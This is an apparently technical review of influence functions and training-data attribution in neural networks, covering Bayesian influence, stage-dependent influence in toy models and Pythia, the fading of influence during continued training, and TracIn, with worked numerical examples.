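The simplest cause is that different examples' gradients shrink at different rates. In a two-class model, the gradient of an example's loss is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the example's label. If $p$ is 0.6 for an ordinary image and 0.1 for a mislabelled one early in training, then $1 - p$ is 0.4 and 0.9, and the mislabelled image's gradient is a little over twice as long (if the inputs are about the same size). Later $p$ might be 0.999 and 0.7, which makes the ratio 300. If the network then memorises the wrong label as well, the ratio falls back towards 1.

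The choice of checkpoint probably matters in the CIFAR-10 experiment. The network ended with 99.6% accuracy on training data in which 10% of the labels were wrong, so it must have memorised at least 96% of the wrong labels. The order in which it memorised them would affect which classes stand out at each checkpoint. Pruthi and colleagues advise against using checkpoints from the very start of training, when the loss fluctuates, or from after convergence, when the gradients are tiny.

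Curvature also changes, and this can reorder examples even when their gradients stay the same. For example, a model might have two parameters, a test gradient of $(1, 1)$ and a damping constant of 0.01. Example A has gradient $(1, 0)$ and example B has gradient $(0, 0.1)$. If the curvature is 1 in the first direction and 0.01 in the second, A scores $1/1.01 \approx 0.99$ and B scores $0.1/0.02 = 5$. If the curvature in the second direction later rises to 1, B's score drops to about 0.1, below A's unchanged score.

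The network also acquires new abilities, which can change how training on one example affects another. Training on one kind of example helps with another while the network is learning what they have in common, but can hurt once it starts to learn the difference between them. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of these changes and tests it on a toy model and on language models.

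### The Bayesian influence function

Lee and colleagues needed a score that makes sense at any checkpoint. They used the Bayesian influence function, which Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, adapted to individual checkpoints. It replaces the single set of parameters $\theta_s$ with a probability distribution over parameters near $\theta_s$. Write $\ell_k(\theta)$ for the loss on example $k$ and $\beta_k$ for its weight, normally 1. The distribution is

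$$p(\theta) \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_k \beta_k \ell_k(\theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta - \theta_s\|^2\Big).$$

Parameters with a low total loss are more probable, and the localising constant $\gamma$ keeps the distribution close to the checkpoint. The score is the rate at which the average loss on example $j$ changes as we raise the weight of example $i$. Differentiating the exponential brings down a factor of $-\ell_i$, and differentiating the normalising constant adds back the average of $\ell_i$:

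$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \beta_i} \mathbb{E}[\ell_j] = -\mathbb{E}[\ell_i \ell_j] + \mathbb{E}[\ell_i]\,\mathbb{E}[\ell_j] = -\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i, \ell_j).$$

The score is therefore the negative covariance of the two losses. If parameters that fit $i$ well also tend to fit $j$ well, the covariance is positive and the score is negative, so a negative score means that $i$ helps $j$. The earlier sections use the opposite sign convention.

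This derivation doesn't require the gradient to be zero at $\theta_s$ or the Hessian to be invertible. Kreer and colleagues show that the leading term of the score is the damped influence formula, with $\gamma$ as the damping constant. The remaining terms depend on the shape of the loss further from the checkpoint.

In the four-example run, the predicted effect of removing $b = 5$ depends strongly on $\gamma$. At the checkpoint $\theta = 1$, the distribution is Gaussian with mean $(8 + \gamma)/(4 + \gamma)$ and variance $1/(4 + \gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0$, the mean is 2, the minimum of the loss, and the predicted change in the average parameter is $-0.75$, which matches the influence formula at the minimum. With $\gamma = 4$, the mean is 1.5, halfway between the checkpoint and the minimum, and the predicted change is $-0.44$. The true first-order effect on the stopped run was $-0.548$.

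For the example with $b = 2$, the predicted effect is 0 when $\gamma = 0$ and $-0.06$ when $\gamma = 4$, while the true effect is $-0.173$. So $\gamma$ changes both the size of the scores and which examples appear to have any influence.

The definition also covers examples that the run has not reached yet, which is useful early in training. Lee and colleagues suggest giving such an example a weight of 0 rather than 1, so that its score describes what would happen if training started to include it.

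Researchers can't compute the covariance exactly for a real network, so they estimate it by sampling. The sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, starts at the checkpoint and repeatedly takes a small gradient step on the loss, adds a pull back towards the checkpoint and a little random noise, and records the losses on all the examples of interest. It avoids inverting a Hessian, and it gives scores for individual tokens without extra computation, because the model computes a loss for each token anyway. The computation grows with the number of samples, since each one needs a forward pass over every example. Kreer and colleagues report that the scores predict retraining about as well as the best approximations to the classical formula.

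### Why a score can change sign between phases

Lee and colleagues base their predictions on singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models where many different parameter settings give the same behaviour. In such models, the most probable region of parameter space can change abruptly as the amount of data grows. A simple solution with slightly higher loss is more probable at first, and a more complex one with lower loss replaces it later.

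The trade-off comes from a formula that gives each region a penalty of $nL + \lambda \log n$, where $n$ is the number of examples, $L$ is the region's mean loss and $\lambda$ measures its complexity. The region with the lower penalty is favored. Suppose the complex solution has a loss that is lower by 0.01 and a $\lambda$ that is higher by 5. At $n = 1{,}000$, its loss term is 10 lower but its complexity term is about 35 higher, so the simple solution is favored. At $n = 10{,}000$, its loss term is 100 lower and its complexity term is about 46 higher, so the complex solution is favored.

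Lee and colleagues call each region a phase. During a transition, the probability is split between an old phase $U$ and a new phase $V$, with shares $\pi_U$ and $\pi_V$. The covariance of two losses then has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i, \ell_j) = \pi_U \mathrm{Cov}_U + \pi_V \mathrm{Cov}_V + \pi_U \pi_V (\mu_{i,U} - \mu_{i,V})(\mu_{j,U} - \mu_{j,V}).$$

$\mathrm{Cov}_U$ and $\mathrm{Cov}_V$ are the covariances within each phase, and $\mu_{i,U}$ is the average loss on example $i$ in phase $U$. The last term, the between-phase part, is close to zero when nearly all the probability is in one phase and largest when the split is even.

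Suppose the within-phase covariance is 0.02 in both phases. From the old phase to the new one, the average loss on example $i$ falls from 1.0 to 0.4, and the average loss on example $j$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The product of the two differences, old minus new, is $0.6 \times (-0.4) = -0.24$.

| Share in old / new phase | Within-phase part | Between-phase part | Score (negative covariance) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
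| 95% / 5% | 0.02 | −0.011 | −0.009 (helpful) |
| 50% / 50% | 0.02 | −0.060 | +0.040 (harmful) |
| 5% / 95% | 0.02 | −0.011 | −0.009 (helpful) |

The score is positive whenever the new phase's share is between about 9% and 91%, and it is negative again once the transition is over. Scores from checkpoints before and after the transition would look normal. If example $j$ instead improved from 0.9 to 0.5, the score at an even split would be $-0.08$, so the transition would appear as a peak in helpfulness. The peak is largest for the examples on which the two phases disagree most, so Lee and colleagues propose using it to identify the examples that characterise a transition.

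The score can also change sign permanently if the covariance has a different sign within the new phase than within the old one. That would happen if two examples share a rule in the old phase but compete in the new one.

### Animals and plants

Lee and colleagues tested these predictions on a two-layer linear network with 50 hidden units, whose stages of learning were already well understood. The network is given one of eight objects, such as a dog, a cat, a sparrow or a pine, and learns to predict its 15 features. The objects divide into animals and plants, then into groups such as mammals and birds, then into species. Earlier theoretical work had shown that the network learns the broad distinctions first.

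Learning comes in stages because the network learns stronger distinctions sooner. The network's version of a distinction with strength $s$ in the data grows along an S-shaped curve from a tiny starting value $g_0$. In suitable units of time, it reaches half its final strength at about $\ln(s/g_0)/(2s)$. With $g_0 = 0.001$, a distinction of strength 3 reaches that point at about 1.3 and one of strength 1 at about 3.5. Adding weight to an example changes $s$ slightly, which affects the loss most while the distinction is partly learned. Before that, the network has hardly begun to learn it, and afterwards little error is left to reduce.

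The sign of an influence score can flip between checkpoints, as a simplified case shows. Suppose a network is learning that animals move, which is true of both dogs and sparrows. It predicts 0.3 for both, and extra weight on the dog raises both predictions to 0.35. The sparrow's loss, measured as half the squared error, falls from 0.245 to 0.211. Later, the network has learned what animals have in common but can't yet tell birds from mammals, so it predicts 0.5 for "has fur" for both. Extra weight on the dog raises both predictions to 0.55, and the sparrow's loss on that feature rises from 0.125 to 0.151.

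Lee and colleagues found this pattern. The dog helped the sparrow while the network was separating animals from plants, and harmed it while the network was separating mammals from birds. Influence peaked when the network's internal representations of the objects split apart.

The Bayesian score and two other measures showed similar curves over training, including the changes of sign. One was an exact formula for this network, which gives the effect of lowering the dog's weight by 10%. The other was leave-one-out retraining, which removed the dog for the whole run and tracked the change in the loss on every other object over time. The ordinary damped influence formula, computed at successive points in training, also gave similar curves, which suggests that the changes are not a product of the Bayesian definition.

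The agreement with retraining is weaker evidence for the sampler, because Lee and colleagues tried many settings and plotted the one with the highest correlation with the leave-one-out results ($\gamma = 5{,}000$). However, the correlation varied smoothly with the settings, so the match was not a fluke of one combination. The toy model is also a very favourable case for leave-one-out retraining, since one object is an eighth of the data and training on the full batch removes the noise from random batches.

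In another experiment, the researchers removed the dog for only 100 epochs, starting at a different point in each run, and added up the change in loss over those epochs. Removal was most harmful to the cat when it began around epoch 3,000 and most beneficial around epoch 6,000, matching the lowest and highest points of the influence curve. The critical period came earlier for the sparrow than for the cat, because the sparrow shares only the broader category with the dog. This confirms that the same example can have opposite effects at different times. The experiment measured the loss only during the removal, so it doesn't show whether the effects lasted to the end of training.

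### Induction and brackets in language models

Lee and colleagues ran a more realistic test on the 14-million-parameter version of Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. They sorted tokens into classes by their role in the text, such as opening brackets, closing brackets, parts of words and "induction patterns". A token belongs to an induction pattern if the same pair of tokens occurred earlier in the text, so that a model could predict the second one by copying. For each pair of classes, they averaged the scores between tokens in one class and tokens in the other. They used correlations instead of covariances because tokens whose losses vary a lot would otherwise dominate.

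The influence of induction tokens on each other started to grow at around step 128, strengthened for about the next 30,000 steps, then fell. Lee and colleagues point out that this agrees with Tigges and colleagues (2024), who found that the induction circuit in Pythia models formed and faded on a similar schedule.

Opening and closing brackets helped each other very early in training but later began to harm each other, much like the dog and the sparrow. A model that is just learning where brackets tend to appear benefits from seeing either kind, but it later has to tell them apart. This result is an average over bracket types. When Lee and colleagues split the brackets by type, opening and closing curly, square and angle brackets came to help each other as training went on, while parentheses did not.

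The public checkpoints are far apart between steps 1,000 and 10,000, so Lee and colleagues trained their own copy of the model and saved it every 100 steps. They measured influence on sequences of random tokens whose second half repeats the first, so the model can predict tokens only by copying. Influence between the repeated parts rose sharply and then levelled off, while influence involving the non-repeated parts stayed low. The rise came just after direct measurements showed that the attention heads that do the copying had begun to form, so the score tracked the new ability with a slight delay.

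### Changing the weight of induction data at different times

If influence changes during training, giving more weight to the same data should have different effects at different times. Lee and colleagues tested this on a transformer with 3 million parameters, trained for 15,000 steps. In each run except a control, they multiplied the loss on induction tokens by 4 for one 500-step window, starting at step 0, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 or 5,000. All runs had the same initialisation and data order. They then compared the runs' induction scores, which measure how strongly an attention head copies from earlier repetitions.

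In the control run, induction heads formed at around step 7,000. Extra weight in the earliest windows delayed them or stopped them from forming properly. Extra weight at steps 2,000–2,500 made little difference, except that the induction score stayed high for longer after its peak. Extra weight in the windows starting at steps 4,000 and 5,000 raised the induction score sharply, and heads formed as early as step 5,000.

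The Bayesian scores from the control run fitted this pattern. The average score between induction tokens fell slowly for the first 2,000 steps and then quickly, so the tokens were helping each other more and more. Extra weight was harmful when the score was relatively high and useful when it was dropping fast.

This is the paper's most direct evidence that timing matters, because the runs differed only in when the extra weight was applied. It is less clear that influence scores are needed to find the right time, because Lee and colleagues didn't compare the Bayesian score with a simpler guide, such as the loss on induction tokens. They also didn't compare it with the classical influence formula. The runs shared one initialisation, so the experiment doesn't show how much the results would vary between seeds. And the score describes the effect of a very small change in weight, whereas the experiment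 used a fourfold increase.

### Bayesian sampling in place of gradient descent

The theory describes a Bayesian learner, whose beliefs shift as the number of examples grows. A real network follows a single path of gradient steps, and at any moment it has one set of parameters rather than a probability distribution. Lee and colleagues describe the link between the two as the main theoretical gap in their work. In their experiments, influence changes as the theory predicts, but the mathematics of the toy network predicts the same peaks and sign changes from gradient descent alone, without Bayesian phases.

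The between-phase term, which is supposed to produce the peak, exists only if the distribution covers both phases, but the localising constant keeps the sampler near one checkpoint. In the toy model, $\gamma = 5{,}000$ would on its own limit each parameter to a standard deviation of about 0.014 around its value at the checkpoint. If the other phase is further away than the sampler can reach, the measured score leaves out the between-phase term.

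Choosing $\gamma$ is a problem for the method in general. Kreer and colleagues, in the March 2026 version of their paper, write that there is no rigorous understanding of how to choose $\gamma$ or the sampling temperature, though both are part of the score's definition. They add that the usual guarantees for the sampler may not hold for neural networks, which could bias the results. The two papers share two authors, Maxwell Adam and Jesse Hoogland, so the experiments on stages of learning are not an independent check of the method.

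For Pythia, Lee and colleagues tried localising constants of 500 and 1,000 and found that the overall pattern didn't change much. However, they ran the sampler for only 200 steps per chain and recorded losses from the first step. At an unconverged checkpoint the loss can still fall, so the sampler may drift towards lower loss during recording. Two examples whose losses fall together during the drift would then appear to help each other. Some of the measured influence could therefore be the shared effect of further training, which appears in the Newton step as the separate constant term $-H^{-1}\nabla J$.

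## How far into continued training do influence scores predict?

An influence score computed at a checkpoint is a forecast about parameters that the run has not reached yet. Scores from different checkpoints often disagree, so a forecast may become inaccurate as training continues. Schioppa and colleagues argue that a score predicts almost nothing after a limited number of further steps, which they call the fading of influence. They support this claim with a formula for how a weight change passes through training, a bound on how far two runs can drift apart, and experiments with two networks.

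### How a weight change passes through training

Suppose training continues from a checkpoint $\theta_0$, and let $J_t$ be the mean loss on the batch at step $t$. In a second run with the same batches in the same order, we lower the weight of example $z$ by $\epsilon$ at every step:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\big(\nabla J_t(\theta_t) - \epsilon \nabla L(z, \theta_t)\big).$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. Write $\delta_t$ for the derivative of $\theta_t$ with respect to $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon = 0$, which is the gap between the two runs after $t$ steps, per unit of weight. Differentiating the update gives

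$$\delta_{t+1} = (I - \eta_t H_t)\,\delta_t + \eta_t g_t, \qquad \delta_0 = 0,$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the batch loss and $g_t$ is the gradient of $z$'s loss, both taken along the original run. The term $\eta_t g_t$ is the new push that the weight change gives at step $t$. The factor $I - \eta_t H_t$ acts on the pushes from earlier steps. Because of them, the second run is at slightly different parameters, so it also gets a slightly different gradient from all the other data.

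Schioppa and colleagues prove this as their Theorem 2, for stochastic gradient descent, in the summed form

$$\delta_T = \sum_{t<T} \eta_t g_t - \sum_{t<T} \eta_t H_t \delta_t.$$

(TracInCP is built on the first sum and leaves out the second.) The derivation doesn't need a convex loss or a zero gradient. For the four-example run that stopped halfway, the recursion with infinitely small steps gives the exact first-order effect, $\frac{2-b}{2} - \ln 2$, which neither version of the influence formula gave.

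Each later training step multiplies the effect of an early parameter change by $I - \eta H$. With a learning rate of 0.1, 100 steps multiply the effect by $1.05^{100} \approx 131$ where the curvature is $-0.5$ and by $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$ where it is $+0.5$. Positive curvature can therefore shrink the difference between the runs with and without the change almost to nothing, and negative curvature can increase it until a linear approximation is no longer accurate.

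New pushes arrive at every step, however. If $g$ and the curvature $h$ stay constant, they add up to

$$\delta_T = \frac{1 - (1 - \eta h)^T}{h}\, g.$$

The table gives the factor in front of $g$, again for a learning rate of 0.1.

| Curvature | After 1 step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | Influence formula ($1/h$) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +0.5 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 1.99 | 2 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 10 | undefined |
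| −0.5 | 0.1 | 1.26 | 261 | −2 |

After one step, the curvature makes no difference, so the dot product of the training and test gradients gives the right forecast. After 100 steps in a direction of positive curvature, the influence formula gives the right forecast. In a direction of negative curvature, the formula has the wrong sign unless the damping constant is larger than 0.5.

A ranking from one checkpoint can become wrong even if the linear calculation stays exact. Suppose the model has two parameters, with curvature $+0.5$ in the first direction and $-0.5$ in the second, and the test gradient is $(1, 1)$. Example A has gradient $(1, 0)$ and example B has gradient $(0, 0.1)$. At the checkpoint, the dot product with the test gradient is ten times larger for A than for B. B overtakes A at step 48, and after 100 steps B's effect is 26.1 against 1.99 for A. Following the recursion would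 have predicted the reversal. So the derivative of the run may still be accurate when a score from one checkpoint stops working.

In a real network, the example's gradient $g_t$ also changes during training. With a curvature of $+0.5$, a change to the parameters shrinks to about a third of its size after 20 steps, so the gap between the runs mostly depends on the example's recent gradients. A score computed from the gradient at the checkpoint therefore becomes less accurate as fast as that gradient changes.

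### A bound on how far two runs drift apart

Theorem 3 concerns the distance between two runs when $\epsilon$ is a definite size. It assumes that the parameters stay in a bounded region. Within it, the weight change alters the gradient by at most $C\epsilon$, and moving a distance $d$ alters the gradient by at most $Ad$, so $A$ caps the curvature in either direction. Write $S$ for the sum of the learning rates over the $T$ steps. Then

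$$\|\theta_{\epsilon,T} - \theta_{0,T}\| \le C\epsilon\, S\,(1 + e^{2AS}).$$

The proof replaces the vectors in the recursion with their lengths. Each step multiplies the existing distance by at most $1 + \eta A$ and adds at most $\eta C \epsilon$. A discrete version of Gronwall's lemma, a standard tool for differential equations, combines these per-step bounds. The resulting bound treats every direction as having the most negative curvature possible. For the example with $C = 1$, $A = 0.5$ and $S = 10$, it allows a distance of about $220{,}000\,\epsilon$, while the actual distance in the worst direction is $261\,\epsilon$. Schioppa and colleagues call the bound "quite pessimistic".

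They conclude from it that once $S$ is large, the distance is no longer of order $\epsilon$, which a first-order expansion requires. That does not follow, because for any fixed number of steps the right-hand side is a constant times $\epsilon$. The constant can be enormous, but the bound still goes to zero in proportion to $\epsilon$, and for a smooth loss the derivative exists at every finite step. As the horizon grows, the derivative is accurate only for smaller and smaller weight changes.

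Suppose a linear forecast is good as long as the two runs are less than 0.01 apart. In the direction with curvature $-0.5$, with a gradient of length 1, a weight change of $\epsilon = 1/100$ stays within this limit for 8 steps. Removing one example out of 50,000 is a change of $\epsilon = 1/50{,}000$, which stays within it for 113 steps. So a weight change 500 times smaller makes the horizon about 14 times longer. If the gap between the runs grows exponentially, the horizon lengthens only slowly as $\epsilon$ shrinks, and in that practical sense Schioppa and colleagues are right that forecasts have a limit. But where the limit lies depends on the size of the weight change.

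### The experiments on BERT and ResNet

Schioppa and colleagues tested the argument by fine-tuning the BERT language model on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and by training a ResNet image classifier from scratch on CIFAR-10. They fixed the order of the batches and the random numbers for dropout, so any difference between two runs could come only from the weight change.

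They first measured the distance between the parameters of two training runs. Both runs started from the same intermediate checkpoint, but one had 16 extra training examples added to every batch with weight $\epsilon$. The distance grew exponentially with the summed learning rate, quickly at first and then more slowly. For BERT, a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the distance in the slower phase had an $R^2$ of at least 0.9 for every $\epsilon$.

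The slope of that line varied between 30 and 130 depending on $\epsilon$. If the distance were proportional to $\epsilon$, changing $\epsilon$ would shift the line up or down without changing its slope. So at least some of these weight changes were too large for a first-order expansion, and the growth rates do not show how the derivative itself behaves. Theorem 3 also covers only plain gradient descent, whereas BERT was fine-tuned with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step using its past gradients. Schioppa and colleagues sketch how to extend the proof to such optimisers but do not carry it out.

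In the second experiment, the researchers tested the scores from a fixed checkpoint on 32 training examples and 16 test examples. For each training example, they continued training from the checkpoint with 1/100 of that example's loss subtracted at every step, and recorded the difference between each test loss and its value in an unmodified continued run. Subtracting the unmodified run's loss removes the shared effect of further training, which distorted the warm-start tests described earlier. At each step, they computed the Pearson correlation between the 512 differences and the scores. They repeated this 9 times with different examples.

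For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps, then fell quickly and oscillated around zero. For ResNet, it was never as high. The score based on gradient dot products peaked at about 0.3 and took more steps to reach zero. A later BERT checkpoint gave the same pattern. Fine-tuning BERT with plain gradient descent made influence fade more slowly, so the optimiser accounts for part of the rapid decline.

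An incidental finding may explain some earlier failures of influence functions. When Schioppa and colleagues used the conjugate gradient method to apply the inverse Hessian, the correlation was around zero from the start. That method assumes a Hessian with only positive eigenvalues, which most networks do not have. The related conjugate residual method does not assume this, and its scores did predict the early steps.

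The fading is hard to interpret because the weight change was so large. On CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, cancelling an example's normal contribution would mean subtracting 1/50,000 of its loss at each step (if the batch loss is a mean). Subtracting 1/100 is 500 times as much, which trains the model strongly against the example instead of just removing it. Schioppa and colleagues didn't repeat the fading test with smaller weights, so it's unclear whether the forecast failed because the change was too large or would have failed for even the smallest change because gradients and curvature had changed.

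They also computed the scores only from fixed checkpoints. Comparing the measured loss changes with the exact derivative of the continued run (a metagradient) would have separated the explanations. If the exact derivative predicted the loss changes long after the scores stopped doing so, the failure would come from the scores rather than the first-order approach.

### Correcting errors in a few steps

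Schioppa and colleagues recommend using influence only for short interventions, and they tested this by correcting wrong predictions. For each misclassified test example, they found the 50 training examples that most supported the wrong prediction, changed their labels to the correct one, and fine-tuned on them for up to 50 steps along with the normal training batches. In a second method, they kept the original labels and fine-tuned on the 50 examples that most opposed the prediction. The baseline was to relabel random training examples whose label matched the wrong prediction.

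On SST-2, both methods corrected far more errors than the baseline. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning on opposing examples did not work, because only 54% of them had the test example's correct label. Relabelling the supporting examples raised the success rate by 2% on average and reduced the number of steps by 6%. Schioppa and colleagues suspect that the gain was small because scores predicted loss changes less well for ResNet.

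The result on SST-2 is useful in practice, but it is weak evidence for a short horizon. The corrections used a learning rate of 0.001, while BERT's original fine-tuning used 0.00001. Fifty steps at the higher rate have the same total learning rate as 5,000 steps at the lower one, and the checkpoint came from step 6,000. So by the measure in Theorem 3, the correction was nearly as long as the fine-tuning before it. For ResNet, 50 steps at 0.001 add up to half of one step at its starting rate of 0.1, which may be another reason for the small gain.

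The test also had no long-horizon condition, so it doesn't show whether the corrections would last if normal training resumed. Relabelling an example is a different intervention from changing its weight, so the scores may be useful for finding examples that matter to a prediction without accurately forecasting the effect of a weight change.

### Smaller weight changes and averaged runs

Wei and colleagues ran a larger version of the fading test that avoids several of these problems. They continued training a small network on each of four tabular datasets, a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, and a BERT model on SST-2. To leave an example out, they subtracted $1/N$ of its loss at every step, which cancels its normal weight over one pass through the data. They averaged the effects over 100 random batch orders and used cosine similarity to compare them with scores from eight methods.

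The gradient dot product often matched continued training well at first, but the match got worse as training continued. For conjugate gradients and LiSSA, two iterative methods that also use curvature by applying the inverse of the Gauss–Newton matrix, the match did not get worse, and on some datasets it improved with more training. But over the lengths of continued training that Wei and colleagues tested, these methods never matched as well as the dot product did at its best.

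This is roughly what the recursion predicts for short and long horizons. Because strong damping reduces the influence score to a dot product, Wei and colleagues suggested intermediate damping to combine a good early match with slower fading, but they did not test it.

Using curvature did not always prevent fading. When continued training used Adam instead of plain gradient descent, the scores from conjugate gradients and LiSSA also peaked and then fell on two of the tabular datasets. The influence formula assumes ordinary gradient steps, so changing the optimiser changes the quantity it is meant to predict.

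Agreement was much lower for every method on CIFAR-10 and SST-2. For BERT, almost all of the measured effects were close to zero, with one or two large ones at either end. In the 2023 experiment, by contrast, the early correlation for BERT was high. The weight changes in that experiment were hundreds of times larger, which may have made the early effects easier to distinguish from noise but caused the linear forecast to fail sooner. The two studies also used different measures of agreement, so the cause of the difference is uncertain. The BERT test with left-out examples made only one pass through the data, at a tenth of the original learning rate, because using 50 left-out examples and 100 batch orders already took about 1,000 GPU-hours.

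Averaging over more batch orders increased agreement with the influence scores on every dataset, and most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20. Some of the apparent fading in a single run is therefore random variation that a score can't predict, even though fixing the batch order makes the comparison between two runs exact.

Wei and colleagues also found that on SST-2 and one tabular dataset, the effects that remained after subtracting a control run all shifted up or down by an amount that varied as training continued. For their main results, they therefore subtracted the average effect over the left-out examples instead of the control run. The shift may come from the lower total weight, which also slowed the descent in the four-example run.

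Influence scores can go out of date even without exponential divergence, as a convex model shows. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression on images of clothing, with a penalty on large weights, until it reached its single minimum. They then ranked training examples by their effect on a test loss under different kinds of further training. The five-step ranking was close to the one-step ranking, but the ranking from the inverse Hessian, which describes full re-optimisation, was nearly uncorrelated with the one-step ranking.

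In that model every direction has positive curvature, so training brings nearby runs closer together. The one-step ranking fails to predict the ranking at the end of training only because effects along low-curvature directions take longer to develop fully. This delay is enough to produce fading, although runs of a deep network can also diverge.

Li and colleagues also tested each linear score on larger changes. Agreement between the inverse-Hessian scores and exact re-optimisation fell as they increased the weight on the example, which supports reading Theorem 3 as a limit on the size of the weight change.

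A linear forecast can fail after even one training step. Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024), in *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, fine-tuned a model on one example at a time and measured the loss on all the others. The gradient dot product of two examples is symmetric, so if it were an accurate forecast, training on either example would change the loss on the other by the same amount. This was roughly true for a small image classifier but generally false for Phi-3, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters. The asymmetry might come from the step size or from an optimiser that rescales gradients, and the plain dot product would miss it in either case. The experiment did not vary the number of steps.

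### Does the distance really grow exponentially?

In the later paper *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) dispute the exponential growth. They trained pairs of small ResNets on CIFAR-10 with identical data and random numbers, and nudged the weights of one network in each pair once. The distance between the networks grew, but not exponentially. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because Kwok's team followed the distance over training time under a falling learning rate, while Schioppa and colleagues plotted theirs against the summed learning rate. The interventions also differ, since Kwok's team did not keep pushing the weights after the first nudge.

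The same experiments give a stronger reason to doubt long linear forecasts. Perturbations of different sizes produced nearly indistinguishable growth curves. A derivative assumes that the final distance between the networks is proportional to the perturbation, so a perturbation ten times larger should leave them ten times further apart. For these perturbations, the runs had therefore left the linear range, whether or not the growth was exponential.

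A nudge causes this more easily early in training. Kwok and colleagues checked whether the two networks ended in the same low-loss region by measuring the loss on the straight line between them. A rise in loss along the line, called a barrier, means the networks reached different regions. Changing a single weight at initialisation was enough to produce a barrier. Nudges 0.5% of the way through training left much smaller barriers, and after half of training only a nudge of 10% of the initial weights' scale produced any. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) reports the same pattern, with a perturbation of size $10^{-7}$ early in training leading to a substantial barrier later.

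*New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) also found that the dot products between the output gradients of different inputs changed a lot early in training and then settled. Gradient-based influence scores are built from the same kind of dot product, so scores computed at a checkpoint after the dot products settle should stay accurate for longer.

That expectation is safer for image classifiers than for language models, for which a late checkpoint does not guarantee that influence scores will predict far into continued training. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training. On two of the five tasks, the most heavily pre-trained model was the least stable. More pre-training could also make fine-tuning on maths problems less stable for OLMo, a larger language model.

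Parameter distance, the quantity in Theorem 3, is also an imperfect guide to a model's behavior. In Kwok's fine-tuned language models, distance had little or no correlation with the size of the barrier. Two runs can move far apart in directions that hardly affect a test loss, and in that case a score could still rank examples correctly.

### When the effect itself disappears

A correlation can also fall to zero because there is no effect left to predict. In *Learned, Then Lost* (2026), researchers injected a single example into small pre-training runs and measured its effect directly. On a measure aimed at the injected text, the effect was large 50 steps after the injection but undetectable at the end of training. In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024), data from the middle of training also gradually lost influence on later checkpoints.

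The recursion gives this result for a single push in a direction of positive curvature, where 0.6% of the push remains after 100 steps, so a forecast of "no lasting effect" would be correct. The 2023 fading test instead lowered the example's weight at every step, so the push never stopped. Positive curvature would then make the effect settle at a steady value rather than vanish, unless the example's own gradient also went to zero.

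In fine-tuning experiments on current language models, influence scores forecast weakly, and effects change over the run. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used influence scores to find examples that affect whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. They tested four open-weight models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and changed 2.5% of the fine-tuning data. For each change, they retrained from the same base model with the same data order and tracked the behaviour throughout.

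Luo's team doubled the weight of the selected examples or deleted them, then retrained from the base model. The effects were unstable and sometimes opposite to the prediction. With other weights, there was still no consistent relationship between the size of the change and its effect. These results don't confirm fading, which would require a good match early on that later got worse. Because retraining started from the base model, the experiment tests the scores against the whole fine-tuning run, not a short continuation from the checkpoint where they apply.

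Rewriting the responses of the same examples worked much better. Teaching the model to decline raised its refusal rate, and teaching it to answer lowered the rate, in both cases by more than rewriting random examples did. Rewriting examples scored as helpful often caused a large early shift that gradually decayed, while the effect of rewriting those scored as harmful could build up slowly and keep growing, although Gemma3-4B did not fit this pattern.

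Luo and colleagues point out that rewriting an example changes its gradient, so the success of rewriting does not confirm the influence formula's prediction about weights. The same is true of the relabelling that corrected BERT's errors on SST-2.

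## Does averaging scores over checkpoints help?

Influence scores from a single checkpoint can go out of date quickly, so one response is to compute them at several checkpoints and combine them. The best-known method is TracIn, with its checkpoint version TracInCP. It adds up the small effects that an example has over the training run, without using the Hessian or assuming convergence.

### From loss changes to gradient products

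Suppose training uses one example per step. The step on example $z_t$ moves the parameters from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$, which changes the loss on a test example. Pruthi and colleagues define the ideal influence of $z$ as the total fall in test loss over the steps that used $z$:

$$\sum_{t:\, z_t = z} \big[ L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta_t) - L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta_{t+1}) \big].$$

Each step belongs to exactly one example, so the scores of all the training examples add up to the total fall in test loss over training. This definition doesn't require training to reach a minimum, but it is impractical because we would have to choose the test examples before training starts and measure their loss at every step.

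A first-order approximation removes that need. A gradient step on $z$ changes the parameters by $-\eta_t \nabla L(z, \theta_t)$, so the test loss falls by about the learning rate times the dot product of the training and test gradients. In a batch of $B$ examples, each gradient has weight $1/B$, which gives

$$\text{TracIn}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{t:\, z \in B_t} \eta_t \, \nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta_t)^\top \nabla L(z, \theta_t),$$

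where $B_t$ is the batch at step $t$. On a small MNIST network, Pruthi and colleagues compared the prediction for each batch with the actual change in test loss at that step. The correlation was 0.978 over 100 test images. The check covers one step at a time, so it doesn't test how the effect of a step carries over into later ones.

The sum still requires the parameters at every step that used $z$. TracInCP replaces them with $K$ saved checkpoints:

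$$\text{TracInCP}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \eta_i \, \nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta_{t_i})^\top \nabla L(z, \theta_{t_i}).$$

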